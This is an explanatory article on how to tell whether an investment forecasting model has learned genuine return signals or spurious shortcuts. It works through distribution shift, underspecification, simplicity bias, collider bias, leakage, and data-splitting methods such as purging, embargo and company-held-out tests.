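# Testing whether an investment AI has learned genuine signals or shortcuts

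## What counts as a signal, a shortcut and a shift in an investment model

An investment model is any trained system that forecasts returns, ranks securities or places trades. It can be anything from a regression with three inputs to a language-model agent that reads the news before trading. Builders can test these models only on past data, and a model can score well on that data by finding either a genuine signal or a spurious one. A genuine signal is a relation between information available at the time and later returns that holds beyond the sample in which researchers found it, for a reason they can state. A spurious signal is an apparent relation that comes from a coincidence of the period, from information the model should not have had, or from luck across many attempts. The two can look identical in a simulation of past trading.

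### How researchers build and score a model

Later work keeps revisiting the example in Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, which uses monthly data on nearly 30,000 US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016. The inputs for each stock start from 94 characteristics, such as its size, its recent returns and how much its price swings. Each characteristic enters once by itself and once multiplied by each of eight economy-wide variables, such as the Treasury-bill rate. Another 74 markers record the industry, which makes 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 inputs. The model predicts the stock's excess return over the following month, which is its return minus the risk-free rate. Training adjusts the model to minimize the error in its forecasts of known returns, usually with a penalty on complexity.

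Gu and colleagues first trained the models on data from 1957 to 1974, used 1975 to 1986 to choose settings such as the strength of that penalty, and evaluated the models on 1987 to 2016. They retrained each model once a year, adding one more year of data. A backtest is any simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past data. A backtest like this one, which repeatedly trains on the past and evaluates on the period that follows, is called a walk-forward test.

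Their measure of accuracy is the out-of-sample $R^2$, which compares the model's squared errors in the test years with those of a forecaster who always predicts an excess return of zero:

$$R^2_{oos} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_{i,t+1} - \hat{r}_{i,t+1})^2}{\sum r_{i,t+1}^2}$$

Here $r_{i,t+1}$ is the excess return of stock $i$ in the following month and $\hat{r}_{i,t+1}$ is the forecast. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one less accurate than always predicting zero scores below 0. The best model, a neural network with three hidden layers, reached 0.40%. When the benchmark is each stock's historical average return instead of zero, every method scores about three percentage points higher, because a single stock's average is so noisy that it predicts returns less accurately than zero does.

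A score of 0.40% would be a failure in image recognition. In markets, however, competition between investors keeps removing whatever is predictable, so most price movement comes from news that nobody could foresee (Kelly and Xiu, 2023, *Financial Machine Learning*). Small scores can still be worth money, so researchers also turn forecasts into portfolios and compute a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A backtest yields a historical Sharpe ratio, calculated from past returns, which CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* distinguishes from an expected, forward-looking one.

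Each month Gu and colleagues ranked all stocks by forecast return, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth (sold borrowed shares to profit from a fall). With a four-layer network and stocks weighted by market value, this portfolio earned an average of 2.26% a month with a standard deviation of 5.80%. Dividing the average by the standard deviation and multiplying by $\sqrt{12}$ gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The same portfolio built on a regression with three inputs had a ratio of 0.61.

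A high Sharpe ratio may only mean that the model has rediscovered something investors can already buy cheaply. Factors are known sources of return that many securities share, such as the market as a whole, value (cheap stocks against expensive ones) or momentum (recent winners against recent losers). To take them out, researchers regress the strategy's return on the returns of the factors:

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 f_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_K f_{K,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

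The slopes $\beta$ measure the strategy's exposure to each factor, and the intercept, alpha ($\alpha$), is the average return the factors don't explain. Against five standard factors plus momentum, the four-layer network had an alpha of 1.76% a month, six times its standard error. Exposure to known factors therefore accounts for only about half a percentage point of the 2.26%.

But alpha depends on which factors are in the regression, so a strategy can have alpha against a short list of factors and none against a longer one. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) reports one alpha against the market alone. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) repeats the regression for six lists, from the market alone up to the five-factor model plus momentum and short-term reversal.

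All these figures are estimates and carry error. Gu and colleagues also used their forecasts to move money in and out of the S&P 500, and achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for buying and holding. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, revisited this setting using confidence intervals that allow for error in the forecasts themselves. The strongest gains of the portfolios that buy and sell short remained statistically significant. No market-timing strategy significantly beat any benchmark, under the new intervals or the conventional ones, so a difference like that between 0.51 and 0.77 could well be chance. Even a statistically significant return in a backtest can come from a rule that nobody would want to rely on.

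### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a vocabulary for such rules. They treat every trained model as a decision rule from inputs to outputs, and sort rules by the tests they pass. Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures of the same kind well, but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned position and ignored shape.

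The sorting gives four groups, and each has a counterpart in investing:

- Some rules fail even on the training data. "Buy companies whose name starts with a vowel" would normally belong here.
- Overfitting rules fit the training data and nothing else. When Gu and colleagues gave an ordinary regression all 920 inputs and no penalty on complexity, its out-of-sample $R^2$ was −3.46%, far worse than forecasting zero for every stock in every month.
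- Shortcuts also pass a same-distribution test, which is a test on held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data. Suppose technology shares lead the market for ten years, and a researcher trains a model on a random four-fifths of the months and tests it on the rest. "Buy technology shares" does well on both parts, and fails once the lead ends.
- Intended rules keep working when conditions change in ways that should not matter. If investors digest earnings news slowly, then "buy after unexpectedly good earnings" should work for technology companies and for railways.

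Telling the shortcut from the intended rule requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data in a known respect, such as period, company or market. More tests on data from the training distribution would not help, because both pass them.

The taxonomy fits markets less neatly than pictures. A rule for telling stars from moons can be right nearly every time, whereas the best stock model removes 0.40% of the squared error, so chance makes all the groups harder to tell apart. The intended solution is also less clear for stocks. Geirhos and colleagues concede that it is "in the eye of the beholder", but people looking at a star agree that its shape is what counts, while nobody can tell by looking at a stock which of its features should count.

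### Three kinds of distribution shift

Shortcuts fail when conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) express this as a difference in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the inputs and $Y$ is the outcome, such as next month's return or whether the market falls. That distribution can be factored as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and the kinds of shift are defined in terms of these factors.

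In a covariate shift the inputs change while their relation to the outcome stays put:

$$P_{train}(X) \neq P_{use}(X), \qquad P_{train}(Y \mid X) = P_{use}(Y \mid X)$$

A model trained on data from a period of near-zero interest rates has to extrapolate when rates reach 5%. Bank shares may respond to such rates exactly as they always have, but the model's training data contains no examples of that response.

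In a label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, $P_{train}(Y) \neq P_{use}(Y)$, usually while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. Suppose a warning sign appears before 60% of the months in which the market falls and before 20% of the others. If the market falls in 30% of the training months, the probability of a fall after a warning is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. Then a long decline begins, and the market falls in half of all months. The sign still appears before the same shares of falling and other months, but the probability of a fall after a warning rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. A model that still estimates 56% takes too much risk.

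The worst case for an investor is a concept shift, in which the relation itself changes:

$$P_{train}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{use}(Y \mid X)$$

A strong employment report tends to lift share prices when inflation is low, but it can push them down when inflation is high, because investors then expect the central bank to raise interest rates. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) measures this kind of shift as the distance between the best forecasting function for a past period and the best one for today, separately from any change in the inputs.

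A concept shift can also happen without any change in the distribution of the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves this for models that rank stocks. If only the relation between inputs and returns changes, the inputs have the same distribution before and after, and so does everything computed from them, including the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. An alarm that relies on inputs alone then does no better than chance at recognising a new regime (a period in which markets behave in a broadly similar way). To be guaranteed to do better, it must use realised returns, which arrive after the money is at risk. Even in hindsight, nobody can know for certain when a real regime began or ended, which is the reason *ProteuS* (2025) gives for presenting a generator of artificial market data.

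How a shift is classified depends partly on the model's inputs. If inflation is an input, the reversal in the employment example becomes part of a single stable relation, and a period of high inflation becomes a covariate shift. Gu and colleagues include economy-wide variables, which partly have this effect. Kelly and Xiu acknowledge that the design still assumes one function holds for all stocks at all times. They call this idea "far-fetched", given how technology, culture and human whims move markets, and regard any success with it as improbable.

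### Where spurious signals come from

Spurious signals come from shortcuts, leaks and selection bias, and a test that catches one of these may miss the other two.

A shortcut relies on a relation that existed in the past data, and an investor who had followed the rule at the time would have made money. Only a change in conditions reveals that the rule is a shortcut.

A leak is information that a model has in a test but would not have had when the investment decision was made. Company accounts are the standard example, since a figure dated December may not be published until spring. Gu and colleagues therefore delay monthly data by up to one month, quarterly data by at least four months and annual data by at least six. Kelly and Xiu add that researchers often leave a gap between the training and validation periods so that returns spanning both do not bias the choice of model. When leaked information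 comes from the future, the inflation of the test score is called look-ahead bias. A language model can introduce this bias if its training text reported how the shares in question performed. No investor could have earned the profits that come from a leak. Testing in a new market or regime may not expose the leak, because it can be present there too, so a tester has to remove the leaked information or use dates after the model's training data end.

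Selection bias is the inflation of a result that comes from reporting the best of many attempts. If a researcher tries 20 independent worthless rules and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 316 factors in the literature and presume that researchers tried many more predictors that failed and went unreported. The same bias arises within a single project when someone picks the settings that scored best on the validation years, which is why Kelly and Xiu want a third set of years that played no part in the choice. But the market as a whole has only a few hundred monthly returns, and after a few rounds of research hardly any of them still count as unseen. Selection bias can occur even when the data are clean and conditions are constant, so a test has to cover the whole search. A placebo test,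 for instance, runs the full research process on data built to contain no signal.

"Selection bias" also has a second meaning. Liu and colleagues, like many writers on machine learning, use it for the way inputs get into a training set, which belongs with covariate shift.

### What makes a signal genuine

On a causal reading, a signal is genuine if the feature itself affects the later return. *Rethinking Beta* (2025) describes errors analysts can make when they infer causes from market data. Economic news or a change in investors' appetite for risk moves a share and the index together, so a regression of one on the other reflects their common cause. An analyst can also create a spurious relation between two variables by conditioning on a third that both affect. For example, among shares that funds bought because they were either cheap or growing fast, cheapness and growth will appear negatively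 correlated, even if they are unrelated in the wider market.

For forecasting, causation asks for a lot. An investor does not need to change the feature, only to read it, and a falling barometer is a good reason to carry an umbrella. A second reading therefore asks only for stability. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the inputs into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$:

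$$P_{train}(x^c \mid y) = P_{use}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{train}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{use}(x^s \mid y)$$

A researcher can check whether a feature is stable, but only under the conditions in the available data. A feature that was stable across every period on record may change in the next one. Liu and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is non-causal and also changes between training and test data.

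Economists tend to add a third requirement, an explanation of why the return exists and why competition has not removed it. The return may be payment for bearing risk, or it may come from a behavioural error such as slow reaction to news, or from a market friction such as a rule that forces some funds to sell. Gu and colleagues insist that a model's forecasts "are only measurements" and that the economist has to add the mechanism. The weakness of this requirement is that a clever person can find an explanation for almost any pattern after seeing the backtest.

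The same signal can pass under one of these readings and fail under another. Once enough funds buy on good earnings news, prices adjust within minutes and the profit disappears; Kelly and Xiu describe reliable patterns that investors have "arbitraged away". A stability test on later years would reject that signal, even though its explanation was right and implied the decline. The rule that buys technology shares, by contrast, can make money for a decade with no economic explanation to support it. Someone who sells insurance against market crashes earns a steady income as payment for the risk of heavy losses in a crash, but in a test on crisis years those losses make the strategy look just like a shortcut that stopped working.

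An explanation is most useful to a tester when it comes before the result, because it implies under what conditions the signal should fail. Profit from other people's errors should shrink as more investors trade on it. Profit from a forced sale should stop when the rule that forces the sale changes. Profit that compensates investors for risk should last, but its largest losses should come in bad times. A signal that fails under other conditions has a problem that its explanation does not cover.

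## Why held-out data from the same distribution cannot expose a shortcut

If a model relies on a shortcut, its score on a same-distribution test can be high and accurate but useless for predicting how the model will perform once conditions change.

Write $P$ for the distribution behind the training data, $Q$ for the distribution the model meets in use, and $R_P(f)$ for the expected error of a decision rule $f$ on data from $P$. The argument has four steps:

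1. Held-out examples are random draws from $P$, so a rule's average error on them estimates $R_P(f)$, and more examples make the estimate more precise. (This assumes that the split does not leak, and that nobody chose the rule because it scored best on those same examples.)
2. An investor makes or loses money under $Q$, so the quantity that matters is $R_Q(f)$.
3. Two rules can have equal errors under $P$ and unequal errors under $Q$. The order can even reverse, with $R_P(f) < R_P(g)$ and $R_Q(f) > R_Q(g)$.
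4. $Q$ does not enter the calculation of a held-out score at any point. The scores would be the same whether $Q$ favoured $f$ or $g$, so they cannot rank the two rules for use after the shift.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. An investment model could similarly recognise a company's industry and forecast whatever that industry earned on average in the training years.

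### An example with two features

Suppose a model forecasts whether the market will rise or fall next month, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Its two inputs each point up or down. The genuine feature matches the market's direction 55% of the time in every regime. The shortcut feature matches it 60% of the time in the training regime and 45% of the time afterwards. The two features are independent given the outcome.

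The best classifier for the training regime adds up the evidence from each feature, measured in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20, \qquad \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41$$

When both features point up, the total is 0.61 in favour of a rise. When the shortcut points up and the genuine feature points down, the total is 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.21, which still favours a rise. The genuine feature can weaken the forecast but never reverse it, so the best classifier always predicts the direction the shortcut indicates.

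The features disagree in 49% of months in the training regime. The shortcut is right and the genuine feature wrong in 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% of all months, and the reverse holds in 0.40 × 0.55 = 22%. The classifier is therefore right in 27/49, or 55.1%, of the disagreements. After the shift, the corresponding shares are 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% and 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%, and the classifier is right in only 40.1% of disagreements.

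| | Held-out data from the training regime | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine feature alone | 55% | 55% |
| Best classifier, all months | 60% | 45% |
| Best classifier, features agree | 64.7% | 50% |
| Best classifier, features disagree | 55.1% | 40.1% |

A researcher who picks whichever rule scores higher on held-out data will probably pick the shortcut, and more data makes this more likely. With 120 held-out months, the shortcut scores higher about 78% of the time, so the researcher has roughly a one in five chance of picking the genuine feature by luck. That chance falls to about 9% with 360 months and below 1% with 1,200.

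Even data from the new regime may not help if the researcher splits the full record at random. Suppose 9 of the 30 years on record come after the shift. A random split puts the same mixture in the training and held-out sets, and the shortcut agrees with the market 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5% of the time in both. It is still more accurate overall than the genuine feature, even though it was wrong more often than right for nine years. It loses that advantage only when more than a third of the months come from the new regime.

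Held-out scores are more useful when the shift from $P$ to $Q$ is small. A rule's error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. In this example the distance is 15 percentage points, and the classifier's accuracy drops by the full 15. But nobody can calculate that distance before data from $Q$ exist.

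### Many models with the same score

In the example above, the shortcut is the stronger feature in training, so any method that minimises error will use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. One of its examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous.

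They argued that many failures have a different cause. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models with roughly the same held-out score. The two-feature example becomes underspecified if the shortcut agrees with the market 55% of the time in training instead of 60%. Following either feature then scores 55% on held-out data, but after the shift the genuine signal still scores 55% and the shortcut scores 45%. The pipeline may return the shortcut rule even though it could have returned the good one, because both have the same held-out score.

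Their simplest example is the standard epidemic model, which has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early case counts depend only on the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, so many pairs of values fit those counts equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

The same thing happens in linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, varying only which variant they used from each cluster of near-duplicates. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Their scores varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. Stock regressions also have near-duplicate inputs, such as the ratios of price to earnings, book value and sales.

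Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training, can produce neural networks that score alike on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Language models trained with different seeds to judge whether two sentences mean similar things had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between each model's gender associations for various professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

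This suggests testing an investment model by training several copies with different seeds and comparing them in a new market regime. If the relation between inputs and returns has changed, all the copies should get worse. If some still perform well and others do much worse, the pipeline was underspecified. If the copies agree, the pipeline may still be underspecified, because changing the seed produces only some of the models it could have returned.

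Held-out scores are still of some use for choosing models. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the larger of two image models had scores with a rank correlation of 0.47 with ordinary test accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge that bigger models with more training data have tended to improve on both kinds of test. A held-out score can therefore help rule out a poor model, but it is a bad way to choose between models that are nearly equal.

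None of their experiments involved investing, where rules that perform almost equally well are probably much more common. In the two-feature example, a true gap of 5 percentage points between the rules is only 1.4 standard errors after 360 held-out months, so even with thirty years of data a researcher would be unsure whether the rules differ at all.

### Why training often settles on the simpler feature

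When any of several features would be enough to separate the classes, the training procedure influences which one the model uses. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight boundaries needed to separate the classes with that feature alone. A linear feature needs one. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four boundaries.

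Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with 50 inputs, one linear and the rest five-band slabs, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. To find out which inputs a network used, they replaced some with random values unrelated to the label. Randomising the linear input reduced the network to guessing, while randomising every slab affected neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The result was the same when they increased the number of slabs to 249. Networks of the same kind learned the slabs perfectly once the linear input was removed, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. For a simplified version of the data, they also proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up relying almost entirely on the linear input.

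In another experiment they made the linear feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each slab still predicted 100%. The networks used the linear feature anyway and scored about 95%. Because the simple feature is worse even on held-out data, a same-distribution test could in principle expose the problem, but only if someone trained a second model without that feature and saw it score higher.

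Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, found a similar effect in photographs. They changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour for all images in a class. A standard network classified 94.01% of clean test images correctly when trained on the original images, but 15.56% when trained on the altered ones. Guessing would give 10%. Other designs, including small vision transformers, failed similarly. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is harder for the model than another.

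Other results limit the claim. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. It supplies a definition and establishes the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If simplicity alone decided what a model learned, copies of one model should all adopt the same shortcut to the same degree, but the copies of a language model that D'Amour and colleagues trained did not. A model's design can also rule out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have sorted stars from moons by position.

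How far this carries over to investing is uncertain. The features in Shah and colleagues' experiments predict the label 95% or 100% of the time, and no feature predicts stock returns nearly that well. Their explanation of shortcuts also depends on a hypothesis that spurious features tend to be simple. Membership of the technology sector fits that hypothesis, since it is simpler than a slow reaction to earnings news that occurs only in companies with few analysts. Momentum is also simple, but many economists consider it genuine.

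### Controlling for a variable that the return affects

A spurious relation can also survive a held-out test because it depends on a variable that the investor will not have in time. López de Prado (2022), in *Causal Factor Investing*, argued that factor findings without a causal theory are likely to be false, because of backtest overfitting and wrong choices of regression variables. López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2024), in *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?*, developed the point about variable choice, focusing on colliders.

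A collider is a variable that both the signal and the return affect. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who estimates the return to high-quality companies and controls for return on equity, which profitability and stock performance both influence. The paper claims that adding such a control improves the backtest, but the strategy loses money in live trading.

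A simulation from *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021), which has nothing to do with finance, is simple enough to work out exactly. Read $X$ as the signal, $Y$ as the return and $C$ as the collider:

$$Y = X + e, \qquad C = 4X + 4Y + u$$

The standard deviations of $X$, $e$ and $u$ are 10, 30 and 10. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone gives the correct coefficient of 1 and an $R^2$ of 10%. With the collider included, the regression becomes

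$$\hat{Y} = -0.99\,X + 0.25\,C$$

and the $R^2$ jumps to 99.4%. The sign on $X$ flips because $C$ is roughly $4X + 4Y$. Anyone who knows $C$ can recover the return as about $C/4 - X$, and in that formula a higher signal means a lower return.

A same-distribution test would not reveal the problem, because the held-out rows also contain $C$ and the $R^2$ would again be about 99.4%. In live trading, $C$ is only known after the return has occurred. An investor left with only the coefficient on $X$ would sell when the signal is high. The signal points in the same direction as the return 60% of the time, so this investor would be right 40% of the time.

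The argument's premise about timing is more secure than its others because it is true by definition: a variable that the return affects must come after the return. A collider therefore cannot enter a forecasting model whose inputs all predate the return, and the publication delays in Gu and colleagues' data are meant to ensure that they do. If a collider did appear in such a model, it would be a leak, and correct dates would remove it. Colliders are a greater danger when researchers explain returns with variables from the same period and investors then trade on the coefficients.

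Dates alone may not be enough if the prices contain errors. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) analyses a related bias in which the same price error affects both the signal and the return. If a recorded bond price is too low, the bond looks cheap, and the return calculated from that price looks high. The errors do not cancel out when researchers buy bonds that look cheap and sell those that look expensive, and sorting bonds into finer groups makes the bias larger. Held-out bonds with the same kind of pricing error would show the same false profit.

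It is much less clear whether colliders have cost investors money. The 2024 paper claims to prove that specification errors can cause systematic losses even when the reward for each factor stays constant and researchers estimate its sign correctly. LeCompte notes in *Inherent Misspecification of Factor Models?* that the 2024 paper consists of logical derivations and contains no empirical test.

In *Causality and Factor Investing*, López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025) applied a causal discovery algorithm, which infers cause and effect from patterns of statistical dependence, to the daily factor returns of 85 Barra models, a widely used family of risk models. For a US model, they used other factors to explain the growth factor's return. Including variables that the algorithm identified as effects of growth gave an adjusted $R^2$ of about 8.5%, compared with 7.8% for the specification they consider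 correct. They also list 26 models in which adding a collider reverses the sign of a coefficient.

The list is less impressive than it looks. Every result appears twice with identical figures, once for the long-term version of a model and once for the short-term version, so there are only 13 distinct cases. Some coefficients are close to zero on both sides of the reversal, such as 0.0003 and −0.0003. The results also depend on the inferred graph. The standard version of this algorithm assumes that no hidden variable drives two of the observed ones, which is hard to believe of factors that all respond to the same economic news. Most importantly, the regressions relate factor returns to one another and do not measure the profit or loss of any strategy.

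As evidence of losses, CFA Institute cites an index of classic US equity factors that has had a Sharpe ratio of 0.17 since 2007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could mean that colliders misled researchers, but it could also mean that the original findings were lucky or that other investors competed the profits away.

The broadest premise is that investment decisions are inherently causal, so a model should contain only variables with a causal justification. This requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know which risk produced a return, but a forecaster doesn't need it. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, and López de Prado and Zoonekynd concede that some models based only on association may forecast well.

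Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show why. In their example an outcome has two causes, one of them hidden, and a third variable $X$ affects nothing but carries information about the hidden cause:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

All the variables on the right have a variance of 1. A model that uses only the observed cause $C_2$ has a mean squared error of 2, and adding $X$ reduces it to 1.5. If noise with a variance above 2 is later added to $X$, a model fitted on the clean data does worse with $X$ than without it. Dropping non-causal variables can therefore protect against such changes, but it reduces accuracy for as long as conditions hold.

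### When the features never separate

Zuo and Wang propose using the new inputs to decide whether a variable like $X$ is still reliable. Extra noise in $X$, for example, raises its variance. But they also show that this method can fail. A change in a hidden cause can alter the inputs in the same way as a change in the variable that stands in for it, even though the variable should be kept in one case and dropped in the other.

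In the two-feature example, the genuine feature and the shortcut disagree in 49% of the training months, so a researcher who suspects the shortcut can study those months separately. That would be impossible if the two features agreed in every month on record. Any rule that uses the shortcut would then have a counterpart that uses the genuine feature and makes exactly the same forecasts. Every score calculated from those forecasts and the recorded returns would be equal for the two rules, whether it covered held-out months, a later decade or only the crises. D'Amour and colleagues describe this lack of disagreement as a lack of positivity, meaning that the combinations of inputs that would distinguish the two rules have no chance of appearing in the data.

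Rare disagreements between the genuine feature and the shortcut help little. If the two disagree in only 12 months out of 360, the other 348 contribute nothing to the comparison. Suppose the genuine feature is right in 55% of disagreements. Over 12 disagreements, it beats the shortcut only 53% of the time, ties 21% of the time and does worse 26% of the time.

A researcher can edit the inputs so that the features point to different predictions and see which one the model follows. This shows which feature the model uses, but not which one returns will follow, because the edited months never happened and have no returns. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that "data cannot replace making assumptions", and here the researcher would have to assume a reason why one feature should affect returns and the other should not.

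Suppose a model buys fast-growing companies, and all its data come from years when interest rates fell steadily. It may profit because investors underestimate growth, or because lower rates raise the present value of distant earnings. No analysis of those years can separate the two explanations, so the researcher needs returns from a period when rates rose.

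## How the way past data are split changes the result

The same model can get different test scores depending on which past observations a researcher uses to train it and which to test it. If a stricter split lowers the score, part of the earlier score came from something the stricter split removed, which may have been a leak or a shortcut.

### Random folds and overlapping returns

Suppose a model forecasts the market's return over the next 12 months at the end of every month. The January forecast covers February to the following January, and the February forecast covers March to the following February. The two outcomes share 11 of their 12 months.

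In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher randomly splits the months into five groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the other four. About 96% of the test months have at least one adjacent month in the training set, and 64% have both.

Those neighbours give the answer away even if returns are pure noise. Write $r_t$ for the market's return in month $t$, and assume that monthly returns are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. Ignoring compounding, the 12-month outcome is

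$$y_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+12}$$

and its variance is $12\sigma^2$. Now "forecast" it with the average of the two neighbouring outcomes. Ten of the twelve months cancel completely, and the error is

$$y_t - \frac{y_{t-1} + y_{t+1}}{2} = \frac{r_{t+1} + r_{t+12} - r_t - r_{t+13}}{2}$$

The error has variance $\sigma^2$, so the $R^2$ is 1 − 1/12, or 91.7%, in a market that nobody can predict at all.

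A flexible model can match a test month to neighbouring months in the training data without seeing the dates, because the Treasury-bill rate and the market's price-earnings ratio move slowly and have nearly the same values in adjacent months. It can then copy the neighbouring months' outcomes. In live trading, those outcomes are not yet known. At the end of February 2010, for example, the latest complete outcome belongs to the forecast from February 2009.

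Random folds also fail for models of individual shares, even when the returns are monthly and do not overlap. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so if some shares from March 2009 are in the training set and others are in the test set, the model can learn from the training shares how the test shares did that month.

### Purging, embargo and walk-forward testing

Splitting the data chronologically removes the problem except at the boundary. For example, a model might be trained on forecasts up to December 2009 and tested on those from January 2010 onwards. The outcome of the December 2009 forecast runs to December 2010, so it shares 11 months with the first test outcome.

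Purging deletes every training observation whose outcome overlaps a test outcome. In this example, it deletes the 11 forecasts from February to December 2009. The January 2009 forecast can stay because its outcome is complete at the end of January 2010, when the model makes its first test forecast. With monthly observations and a horizon of $h$ months, purging removes $h - 1$ observations at each boundary. The gap that Kelly and Xiu recommend between training and validation periods serves the same purpose.

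An embargo is an additional gap after the test period. It matters when researchers train on data from both sides of the test period, which they may do when the record is short so that every year is used once as test data. Suppose the test forecasts run from January 2005 to December 2009. Purging deletes the 11 forecasts before that period and the 11 after it, from January to November 2010. The December 2010 observation stays in the training data because its outcome starts in January 2011. But if one of its inputs is the market's return over the past 12 months, that input is the outcome of the last test forecast. An embargo of 12 more months, through November 2011, removes every observation whose inputs include data from 2010. No embargo is needed before the test period, because test inputs that include data from the earlier training years contain only what an investor would have known at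 the time.

Even with an embargo, a model trained on the 2010s and tested on 2005 to 2009 has an advantage no investor had, because its training data reflect which relationships persisted. A walk-forward test avoids this by training only on data from before each test period. It needs purging but no embargo. However, the early models have little training data, and the test produces only one historical sequence of results.

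Researchers can also choose observations that never overlap. In *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) forecast 12-month returns only once a year, from July to June, so there are no overlapping observations to purge. Their walk-forward design otherwise closely follows that of Gu and colleagues, and their test years are 1987 to 2019.

### Holding out whole companies

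Dates are only one way to divide the data. A model can also learn to recognise individual companies, and a chronological split will not expose this if the same companies appear on both sides.

*Shortcut Learning in Financial Text Mining* (Caron, 2022) tested for shortcuts in financial sentiment classification, where a model decides whether a text about a company is favourable or unfavourable. Traders often feed such classifications into investment models. If most training posts about Tesla are favourable, a classifier can do well by treating the word "Tesla" as good news.

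Public datasets were mostly too small or did not record which company each text was about, so Caron collected and labelled posts from Twitter about ten large US companies in five sectors. Caron (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sequential Data*, a doctoral thesis, describes three ways of splitting them:

- a random split, with posts about every company on both sides
- a company split, in which all posts about a given company are either in the training set or in the test set
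- a sector split, which does the same for whole industries.

Caron fine-tuned four transformer language models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BART) under each split. The models consistently scored worse on unseen companies than under the random split, with error rates up to 29.7% higher. On unseen sectors, error rates were up to 27.2% higher. If these are relative increases, as the wording suggests, a classifier that got 20% of posts wrong under the random split would get up to about 26% wrong on new companies.

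The drop alone does not prove that the models had used company names as a shortcut, because posts about an unfamiliar company also contain unfamiliar words, and a classifier without any shortcut could struggle with those. Caron therefore repeated the comparison after removing names, mentions and hashtags, and then also filtered out other words strongly associated with one company. These steps reduced the drop by up to 52% under the company split and 59% under the sector split, so company-specific language accounted for a good part of it. But a smaller drop makes a model more useful only if the model gets better on new companies, and the drop can also shrink because the model gets worse on familiar ones.

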